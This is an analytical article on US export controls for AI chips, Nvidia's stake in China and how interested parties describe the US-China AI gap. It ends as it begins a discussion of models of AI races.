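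The Trump administration's decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule also affected the renting of computing power. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer based outside a list of trusted countries wanted help training a very powerful model. That warning had no force once the rule was dropped. Anyone shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence under an older requirement, which BIS restated in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

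The decisions on Nvidia's H20 chip are the hardest to separate from DeepSeek. Amodei had called for a ban on the chip in his January essay, and less than three months later the government required a licence to export it. Nvidia told shareholders that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months after that the government reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His defence assumes that Chinese developers would otherwise do well enough with Chinese chips, which is close to the argument that controls backfire.

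President Trump's administration refused in November 2025 to allow exports of a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, but was reported in December to be ready to allow the H200 itself, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In January 2026, BIS published terms in the Federal Register that limit sales to China to half of American sales of the same product and require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

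Beijing then discouraged the purchases to protect its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware, in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, reported exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China's own limits weaken the claim that American controls caused Nvidia to lose its Chinese sales.

Officials and their advisers did cite Chinese models outside the text of the rules. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot over both its model and its chips. Earlier that year, in March, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treated China's open models as evidence of a gap in the policy. Open models take less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect industrial data even if the controls on training succeed.

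### The rule on overseas data centres

Under the rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing power as H100s, would be well over the limit.

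The rule also applies after chips are delivered, so a data centre needs a licence if it starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers anyone who uses rented chips to train models for Chinese companies, which closes a way around it. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exemption for American companies that report them.

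BIS said the rule closed a loophole that let Chinese companies reach restricted chips from abroad. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the administration had resisted such rules until the scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. The scandal therefore looks like a more immediate cause of the rule than Kimi K3.

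The effect depends mainly on how much renting the rule stops. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in models, because followers can distil or steal leading models.

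Gaps in the rule could reduce its effect. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if officials read it broadly.

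Megaspeed's case gives reason to doubt enforcement of the chip export controls. The Singapore-based company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Commerce did not blacklist it until November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the delay on Commerce, saying it "has the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts asked Commerce to explain the delay to Congress.

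Chinese companies reacted within weeks. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Both companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other sources of income. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed because they lose money and need new models to keep raising funds. AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, describing the combination of chip limits and blocks on distillation as a short-term "total lockdown". Companies that only build products on existing models reported little effect.

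These are mostly forecasts, not measured effects. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, so most rented clusters could still legally run in early December. Executives may also have reasons to sound pessimistic, such as preparing investors for model delays.

Some of the reaction fits the argument that controls backfire. AFP reported that DeepSeek was training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Wu said that Alibaba was training the next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But the total supply would be small, so even that share would not replace what Chinese companies have been renting. Chinese factories still can't make the most advanced chips, and only about a fifth of the newest memory from CXMT, a leading Chinese producer,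 is usable.

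## Why would a chipmaker say that China is nearly level?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said repeatedly since 2025 that China is only just behind the United States. Executives seldom talk up their rivals, because shareholders may believe them and sell. But Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips in China, and officials have less reason to refuse if Chinese companies can buy something nearly as good from Huawei.

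Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year. If Huawei can supply all 100, blocking Nvidia's sales leaves China with 100 units, and the revenue goes to Huawei. If Huawei can supply only 30, blocking Nvidia's sales leaves China with 30. Nvidia loses sales either way, but the United States gains a lead only if Huawei falls short. Nvidia therefore benefits when U.S. officials believe that Huawei can fill the orders, whether or not it can.

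### What Nvidia had at stake

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, gives its revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. It was $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024, $25.0 billion in the next year and $19.7 billion in the year after that. China's share of total revenue fell from about a fifth to 9%, mostly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. (News reports often give $17 billion for the middle year, from an older way of assigning sales to countries.)

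The sharpest loss came from the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that the new licence requirement would cost it $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2025). This was a write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of chips and purchase commitments that Nvidia no longer expected to use. The final charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused about $1 billion of materials, Fortune reported in June. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Its revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion in the following quarter.

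Nvidia's warnings to shareholders grew stronger over the next year. In an August 2025 filing, it said it might be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, Fortune reported. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia said this had already happened, and that its absence had helped competitors gain customers and developers who could help them challenge it worldwide.

Washington was only partly responsible by then. The US government had begun to license small sales of the more powerful H200, but Beijing restricted the purchases, and Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. It took a $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s. Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* reported that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips from the same generation to China in the next quarter, about 2% of its data-centre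 revenue. That November, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had since stopped the licensed H200 shipments, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

"Foreclosed" applies only to data-centre chips. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia still received $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China, twice as much as a year earlier. Less than $0.9 billion of that could have come from licensed data-centre chips shipped to China. The rest presumably came from gaming and workstation chips, and from equipment that Chinese-owned companies bought for use abroad.

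Future sales in China mattered more to Nvidia than immediate ones. Huang put the country's AI market at $50 billion and warned that losing access to it would be a "tremendous loss" for American companies (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*). The $50 billion is equal to almost a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. The immediate cost is smaller than it sounds, since a company with more orders than it can fill can sell many of its chips elsewhere. Nvidia could not easily do this with the H20, because other customers could buy better chips.

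### What Huang said, and about what

Huang's best-known remarks cover several subjects. The table gives them in order.

| Date | Words | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "China is not behind" | Reporters in Washington | Chinese technology, after he had singled out Huawei |
| May 2025 | Export control was "a failure" | Computex trade show, Taipei | American chip rules |
| September 2025 | China is "nanoseconds behind" | BG2, an investment podcast | Making chips |
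| October 2025 | "From 95% market share to 0%" | Interview with Citadel Securities | Nvidia's share of China's market for AI chips |
| October 2025 | "Absolutely yes", the US could fall behind | Nvidia's conference in Washington | The number of AI researchers from China |
| November 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Financial Times | Energy costs and regulation |
| November 2025 | China is "nanoseconds behind America in AI" | Nvidia's clarification, hours later | AI in general |

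The April remark shows how easily the subject can change. King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, reported that Huang called China a growing technology rival and singled out Huawei, then said that China was "not behind" and that the US and China were "very, very close". On the same visit, he asked the Trump administration to change the export rules.

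Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI* reported Huang's remark as a statement about AI and treated Huawei as a separate point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CEO says China is not far behind the U.S* explained that Huang was mainly talking about hardware, but its headline referred to "AI capabilities". Anyone who read only the headline would probably have thought of chatbots. Neither report is plainly wrong, because Huang was answering reporters' questions and did not say what China was close behind in.

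In November, Nvidia itself made the same change, widening a remark about chips into one about AI as a whole. Huang told the Financial Times that China would win, citing its cheap energy and lighter regulation. Nvidia then issued a clarification in his name that withdrew the prediction. It began "As I have long said" and put China nanoseconds behind America "in AI". When Huang said "nanoseconds behind" on the podcast in September, he was ridiculing the idea that China could not build AI chips.

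According to Semafor, Huang made the October remark about falling behind while arguing for immigration, on the grounds that half of the world's AI researchers come from China. That argument has little to do with Huawei or chip sales.

In May 2026 Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had largely conceded China's AI chip market to Huawei and Chinese chipmakers were doing well because Nvidia had left. *Nvidia thừa nhận mất thị phần chip AI Trung Quốc* (dientuungdung.vn) reported that he expected no loosening of the controls. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026).

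### Good models on few chips, or China's own chips

Some claims that China has caught up can hurt Nvidia. A Chinese company that needs very few chips to build a good model threatens Nvidia's sales everywhere, which is why its shares fell so far in January 2025. On the day they fell, Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "an excellent AI advancement". It added that DeepSeek had used chips that complied with the export controls, and that running such models takes large numbers of Nvidia's processors.

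The statement responded to investors' fear that demand for chips would shrink and to officials' suspicion that DeepSeek had used chips it should not have been able to buy. Nvidia was trying to persuade investors that everybody needed more of its chips, so it had no reason at that moment to argue that Chinese companies could manage without them.

In April and May, after Washington had restricted the H20, Huang said that controls had failed and that China had strong chips of its own. That is compatible with his January message that AI needs many chips, since Huawei could supply them. But the January message alone supports the controls, because if running good models takes large numbers of Nvidia's processors, withholding them should hurt China.

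Strong Chinese chips help Nvidia's argument against export controls only up to a point. If Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's and just as plentiful, lifting the controls would bring back few sales. Nvidia needs officials to believe that Chinese companies would still prefer its chips but can get by without them. It gains only from the belief, because Huawei would compete with Nvidia in other countries if it really had caught up.

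Nvidia benefits when Chinese models run on its chips. It told shareholders that the popularity of open-weight models increases the use of its products, and that a restriction on supporting Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, could hurt its business. It also warned that the same models would reduce demand for its products if developers mainly ran them on competitors' chips.

### How close are Huawei's chips?

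Huawei's chips are much further behind than "nanoseconds" suggests. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips. It estimated that the Huawei system could do about 300 quadrillion operations a second and the Nvidia system about 180 quadrillion. That is 0.78 quadrillion per Huawei chip and 2.5 quadrillion per Nvidia chip, so one Huawei chip does a little under a third of the work. The Huawei system also used about four times as much electricity.

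Reports that Huawei's system was competitive with Nvidia's could be accurate because Huawei matched Nvidia's system by using more than five times as many chips. That is a reasonable choice given China's plentiful electricity, but it uses up a lot of advanced chips, which China cannot make enough of.

On paper, Huawei's 910C, which began shipping widely in 2025, can do fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's H100, which reached customers in late 2022. By that measure, Huawei is more than two years behind on a single chip, whereas most estimates put Chinese AI models three to eight months behind American ones. "Nanoseconds behind" was therefore a greater exaggeration about chips, its original subject, than about AI models.

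The 910C does better against the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. The H20 does only about 0.15 quadrillion operations a second, a fifth of the 910C's figure. But it reads its memory faster, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, and Nvidia's software is more mature. In August 2025 Fortune still judged the H20 ahead of anything Chinese companies could produce. A Chinese buyer could reasonably prefer either chip, depending on the task.

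Training a model is harder than using it to answer questions, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek's reported return to Huawei chips in late 2026 suggests that Huawei has since made progress.

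Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The market research company IDC later counted more than 300,000 in the first half of the year, according to the German report *Druck für die NVIDIA-Aktie*. Huawei may have shipped chips assembled from stockpiled parts, or Kessler and IDC may have counted different products. A low estimate also suited the US government, which was defending its export controls.

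IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 are the best available evidence on whether Chinese suppliers filled the gap that Nvidia left. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% to 678,000 chips, or 34% of the market, while Huawei's rose to 572,000, or 28%. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier. IDC's percentages imply that total shipments rose from about 1.9 million to about 2.0 million, so Chinese suppliers replaced the missing Nvidia chips roughly one for one.

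This supports Huang's claim, with two large qualifications. IDC counted chips, not computing power, so a modest chip from a small Chinese maker counts as much as a powerful one. And China's supply grew by only about 5% in a year when Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue roughly doubled. Chinese companies replaced the chips they had lost but did not keep pace with their American competitors.

Nvidia's 34% is also hard to reconcile with Huang's claim in October 2025 of a 0% share, reported in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Nvidia's licensed sales are too small to explain the 34%. They were zero in the quarter to April 2026 and under $0.9 billion in the next, which is fewer than 90,000 chips even at $10,000 each. IDC did not disclose which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Huang may be right about Nvidia's legal sales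 for Chinese data centres even if hundreds of thousands of its chips still arrive by other routes.

If so, Chinese companies are taking legal risks and probably paying extra to get Nvidia chips. They would have little reason to do that if Huawei's were nearly as good and easy to buy. Huawei plans to ship a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. It could narrow the gap, but nobody outside Huawei has published tests of the chip.

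### Nvidia's case

Huang may believe what he says. He has told shareholders much the same thing as officials, and telling shareholders that a rival is strong is not obviously in his interest. Nvidia is also liable for misleading statements in its filings, and it has named the loss of China there as a threat to its position worldwide. But the filings are milder than Huang's interviews. In them, Nvidia describes growing competitors but never says that China is nanoseconds behind. Nvidia has also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecasts, so Huang's warnings about Huawei hurt it less with investors than they would have in 2024.

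Nvidia's most substantial argument is that the controls fund its competitors. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's H20 buys Huawei's Ascend instead, and Huawei can spend the money on improving the chip. More customers also mean more engineers writing software for Huawei's chips and reporting faults. The near-doubling of Huawei's shipments fits this argument. But Huawei's output depends heavily on Chinese factories' ability to make advanced chips and fast memory, which extra revenue improves only slowly. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases also suggest that it would probably have backed Huawei whatever Washington did.

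Nvidia also argues that dependence on American technology is an advantage in itself. It told investors on a call in November 2025 that America must be the "platform of choice" for every commercial business, including those in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. Programmers who build on Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, so each sale makes the next more likely. This dependence would help American companies commercially, but it gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply. Chinese companies that expect a cutoff have a reason to reduce their dependence early.

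The bipartisan House China committee rejected the idea that Chinese chips could already replace Nvidia's. In July 2025 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Department to oppose renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, arguing that it was well beyond what China could make for itself and would add substantially to China's AI development. The committee's April report on DeepSeek had also stressed that the company's models relied on Nvidia's chips, which makes DeepSeek weaker evidence that China can manage without them.

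Amodei, of Anthropic, has given the most direct reply to the argument about dependence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. He accepted that China would eventually make good chips, but put it several years behind in producing them in quantity, and expected the most important advances in AI within those years. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls help it.)

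Huang and Amodei could agree on every figure about Huawei and still disagree about export controls, because they disagree about which years matter. If Amodei is right about the timing, keeping Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software until 2035 matters much less than the models that Chinese companies could train on Nvidia's chips in 2027. If AI develops more slowly, Huawei has time to use its protected home market to become a serious competitor abroad, and Nvidia's warning is more convincing.

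## Who else gains from a small gap, and who from a large one?

Others besides chipmakers have a stake in how large the gap looks. In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should contain. AI companies, think tanks and trade groups were among those that replied, according to Just Security. The replies are useful evidence because each AI company described the race with China and made its requests to the government in the same document.

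### American laboratories

OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March. It described R1 as "at best on par with several US models", but wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Its description of R1 was about right, since the model was a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI then asked for relief from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted works, chip controls that would still let American companies expand abroad, public support for data centres and power lines, and faster government purchasing.

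A narrow lead supports some of these requests better than others. The copyright argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Chinese developers will train on any data they can get, copyrighted or not.
2. If the law stops American companies from doing the same, Chinese developers will have more data.
3. More data makes better models, and America's lead is "far from guaranteed".
4. So Washington should protect AI training as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

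The second step ignores the possibility that American companies could pay for the data. Without fair use, they would lose some data and face large costs, which OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding however far behind China was. OpenAI also complained about 781 proposed state AI bills. The company had a point that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, but protection from liability would have been just as valuable to it if DeepSeek had never existed.

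One of OpenAI's smaller proposals would have given benchmark scores a direct commercial value. OpenAI wanted faster security approval for AI companies that sell to federal agencies, and suggested that the criteria could include US incorporation and a model in the top 20 on a recognised test such as MMLU.

Anthropic (2025) had replied a week earlier. It focused more on R1's behavior than on how close R1 was, reporting that the model answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. It thought existing export controls had worked, and wanted stricter ones "to widen the U.S. AI lead". Like OpenAI, it asked for more electricity (50 gigawatts for AI by 2027) and more federal purchasing of AI.

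The two companies disagreed about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had not yet dropped. OpenAI wanted to put more countries in the most trusted group and end the limits on how many chips they could buy. Anthropic wanted officials to consider lowering the limit on what less trusted countries could buy without review, then 1,700 H100s per order. Both companies were looking at the same Chinese model, R1, in the same month, so their different views of it can't explain much of this disagreement.

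Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost it no chip sales, because it doesn't sell chips. But Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee in December, said Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies based in places like China. Anthropic presumably lost some revenue this way, which is evidence that its concern is sincere. Because it already refuses these customers, a government ban on such sales would also hurt its American rivals more than Anthropic.

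### Ahead, but in danger

Anthropic has kept asking for stricter chip controls while its description of the gap has changed. Two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former White House official Matt Pottinger argued for strong controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), which described China as "trying to catch up". After R1, Amodei called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated", but thought the controls were "even more existentially important" than a week before. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published that May, described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" and still called for tighter controls.

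These positions are consistent if chips largely determine who leads, because the controls would then protect a large lead and help rebuild a small one. But if Anthropic would recommend the same policy whatever the size of the gap, readers can infer little about that size from its recommendation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed that America was ahead and could soon lose its lead. Making both claims lets a company praise past policy and ask for more of it. A company that reported a safe lead would give officials little reason to hurry, and one that reported defeat would worry its customers and imply that help had come too late.

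*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern among people who expect the first country with advanced enough AI to dominate the rest. Some of them hope that democracies will stay ahead and then persuade other countries to accept limits on AI. They are seldom confident of this, because they consider China a serious contender, so they present their plans as "competitive imperatives". Amadori and colleagues have an interest here too. One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, and a race makes it harder for ControlAI to campaign against building AI that far exceeds human ability.

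Security hawks, who see China mainly as a military rival, have the most to gain from combining the two claims. If the gap is very large, Congress has little reason to tighten the controls, and if it has closed, the controls look like a failure. John Moolenaar's House committee treated DeepSeek both as a threat and as dependent on American chips. Pottinger has spent years arguing for a harder line on China, and his article with Amodei shows that the hawks and the laboratories do not always make their arguments independently.

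None of this makes the combination false, since America can be seven months ahead and still lose its lead. But it matters what size of gap would make the speaker withdraw the request, and most of these documents don't give one.

### Investors and paid influencers

Investors also gain when the public sees Chinese AI as a threat. Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in American AI companies. If Washington responds to the perceived threat with money and lighter rules, companies like those benefit.

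In May 2026 WIRED reported that a non-profit called Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged them to discuss how Chinese progress could threaten American jobs, private data and national security. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums).

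In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project accused the network of running undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram and of seeking out "left-of-center" influencers. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so it has reason to describe the campaign harshly. The two accounts also differ on who paid. The Tech Oversight Project named companies, including OpenAI, while IBTimes UK wrote of "major figures" in the technology industry, whose personal donations would not be the same as donations from their companies.

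The advertisements don't seem to have relied on any measurement of the gap, since a warning about Chinese progress works about as well whether the lag is three months or ten. They are also harder to discount than OpenAI's letter, because readers of the letter know who wrote it and what the company wants, while viewers of an undisclosed advertisement see only someone they already follow who seems worried about China.

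### Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories need investors to believe that they are close to the frontier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It lost about $680 million in 2025 on revenue of about $105 million (Fortune, 2026). Its market value still rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, or about 620 times its 2025 revenue. At that price, investors are betting on the company's future, and a model that seems nearly level with Anthropic's makes the bet look better.

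In June, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 roughly matched recent Anthropic models in coding. Shortly afterwards, CAISI reported that the company planned a second listing in Shanghai. Investors valued Moonshot at $10 billion in January. By April it was reportedly considering a Hong Kong listing, and three months later it released Kimi K3. Ivan Su of Morningstar told the Hindustan Times that for laboratories without other income, "stalling out is an existential risk".

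Given these incentives, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, made a surprising statement. Two days after the listing, Z.ai and Tsinghua University hosted a conference in Beijing, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translated in part. Tang told the audience that some people thought Chinese models had surpassed American ones, but that "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that most American models are closed. A Chinese model can therefore lead the open-weight rankings without coming near the strongest American models.

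The moderator later asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question", because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He put the chance at 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic".

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gave Lin's figure as less than 20% and attributed the admission to the whole industry, but the panel was more divided. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance was "actually quite high", provided China could solve problems such as making its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

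### Did the pessimism serve a purpose?

Tang and Lin stood to gain from sounding worried. Lin said that American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and that Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers. Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for risky work. The moderator closed by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI. A gap that might be widening gives officials and investors in Beijing a reason to provide both.

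The remarks may also have been useful for obtaining chips. That same month, Washington published terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and Beijing then discouraged most companies from buying it. When an Alibaba researcher complains about a chip shortage, it gives Beijing a reason to ease that pressure. There is no evidence that Lin or Tang had this in mind.

In Washington their remarks were more likely to hurt them. Anthropic argued in its May paper that Chinese AI leaders "confirm the impact of export controls", and that the main voices calling the controls futile were Chinese officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". A laboratory leader who wanted Washington to relax the controls would have done better to say the controls made no difference. So the pessimism was useful to the speakers in Beijing but harmful in Washington, which makes it better evidence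 than a claim of parity, though it was not entirely against their interests.

Tang later sounded more confident. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". This was a fairly modest claim, because a model six months behind Fable would arrive in December 2026. In October he was cautious again, telling China Daily that China still had to catch up in chips and basic AI design. He may have changed his mind as Z.ai's models improved, or spoken differently to different audiences. His June reply came within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, when sounding confident was most useful to the company.

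### Chinese state media and American officials

Chinese state media gain from a small gap because it reflects well on the country and suggests that American controls have failed. The China Daily article in October also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind. Most measurements of the gap are larger.

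State media can sometimes report someone else's claim that the gap is small. CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025) reported OpenAI's view that the American advantage was shrinking. The claim suited both OpenAI, which wanted help from Washington, and the Chinese state broadcaster, which wanted to show Chinese strength. A reader who saw it in both places would still have had only one source. State outlets sometimes publish unwelcome claims too. Anthropic cites an article in one that called distillation from American models a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend.

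American officials gain more from a large gap, especially if they run the policies that are supposed to maintain it. Three days after R1's release, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. OpenAI quoted the order at the top of its letter. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", he credited an industry that his department both promotes and regulates.

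Officials still need a threat to justify what they ask for. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) treated burdensome state rules as a danger to American innovation. A strong Chinese model is awkward for an official who has claimed dominance, but less so if the official can accuse its developer of theft. If Moonshot copied Anthropic, as the White House alleged in July 2026, then Kimi K3 is evidence of American strength and Chinese dishonesty. This explanation would be convenient for the White House whether or not it is true.

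### People who want to slow down

A large gap helps people who want to slow frontier AI development, because they have to answer the objection that China would overtake the United States. If the United States leads by seven months and China keeps going at full speed, the United States could pause for about seven months before losing its lead. Someone who wants a two-year pause needs a two-year lead or an agreement with China.

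In its May paper, Anthropic makes a related argument without asking for a pause. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, and that safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength. Anthropic also builds the models, so this lead would protect its business as well as give time for safety work. Quartz read one of Amodei's essays as a "positioning statement" from a chief executive who asks society to restrain a race his company is in.

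Advocates of slowing down can also argue that China isn't racing, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* does. That argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Some advocates may even prefer a small gap, since two countries that both doubt they can win have more reason to sign a treaty.

### Claims and stakes side by side

| Actor | Claim about the gap | Policy or benefit sought | Stake |
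|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Lead "not wide" and "narrowing" | Relief from state laws, fair use, infrastructure support, federal contracts | Competes with free Chinese models, trains on copyrighted work |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | America ahead, Chinese laboratories "not far behind" | Tighter chip controls, action on distillation, more power | Competes with Chinese laboratories, sells no chips |
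| Build American AI, 2026 | Chinese progress is a threat | Public support for American AI | Technology-industry donors |
| Security hawks | An advantage that China is trying to erase | Stronger export controls | Influence over China policy |
| Z.ai, June 2026 | Level with recent Anthropic models in coding | Investors and customers | Large losses, planned second listing |
| Tang Jie and Justin Lin, January 2026 | Gap may be widening, 20% chance of leading | More computing power, capital and research time | Their companies' chips and funding |
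| Chinese state media | A gap of about 3%, or a few months | Less faith in American controls | National prestige |
| US officials | America dominates | Credit for policy, action against theft | Reputation of their own departments |
| Advocates of slowing down | Enough of a lead to allow caution, or no race | Slower frontier development | Makes their proposal look less risky |

### How to weigh interested testimony

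A claim can be true even if its source benefits from it. OpenAI was roughly right about R1, and David Sacks's estimate of the American lead was close to the measurements. Readers can't reject every such claim, because almost every source has an interest.

A better rule is to ask how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. In odds, this is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

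Suppose a reader thinks the American lead is as likely to be narrowing as not. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of reporting a narrowing lead when it was true and a 60% chance when it wasn't, the report is 1.5 times as likely if the lead is narrowing. The reader's confidence should then rise from 50% to 60%. If Tang had a 30% chance of telling a Beijing audience that the gap might be widening when it was, and a 5% chance when it wasn't, the remark is six times as likely if the gap is widening. Confidence in a widening gap should then rise from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a statement that hurts the speaker's interests should move a reader further.

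The rule has a limit, because a candid speaker can still be wrong. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag show little sign of the widening gap Tang described, and he could not see inside American laboratories. Lin's account of how Alibaba used its own computing power deserves more trust than his 20% figure, because he knew about the first directly and was guessing at the second.

Agreement between opponents is also weaker evidence when both sides gain from the same claim. Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories want opposite things from Washington, yet both say that a shortage of chips holds China back. Anthropic's case for the controls depends on that being true, and the laboratories need people to believe it to get more chips.

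## Does believing that a rival is close make competitors less careful?

A claim that a rival is close can do harm even if it is true. A company that expects to lose its lead may test its next model less thoroughly to release it sooner, and its rivals may then do the same. Economists and political scientists have been building mathematical models of such races for more than a decade. A close race can be dangerous in these models, but they differ on when, and few experiments have tested their predictions on people.

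### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their race has these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and a maximum called μ.
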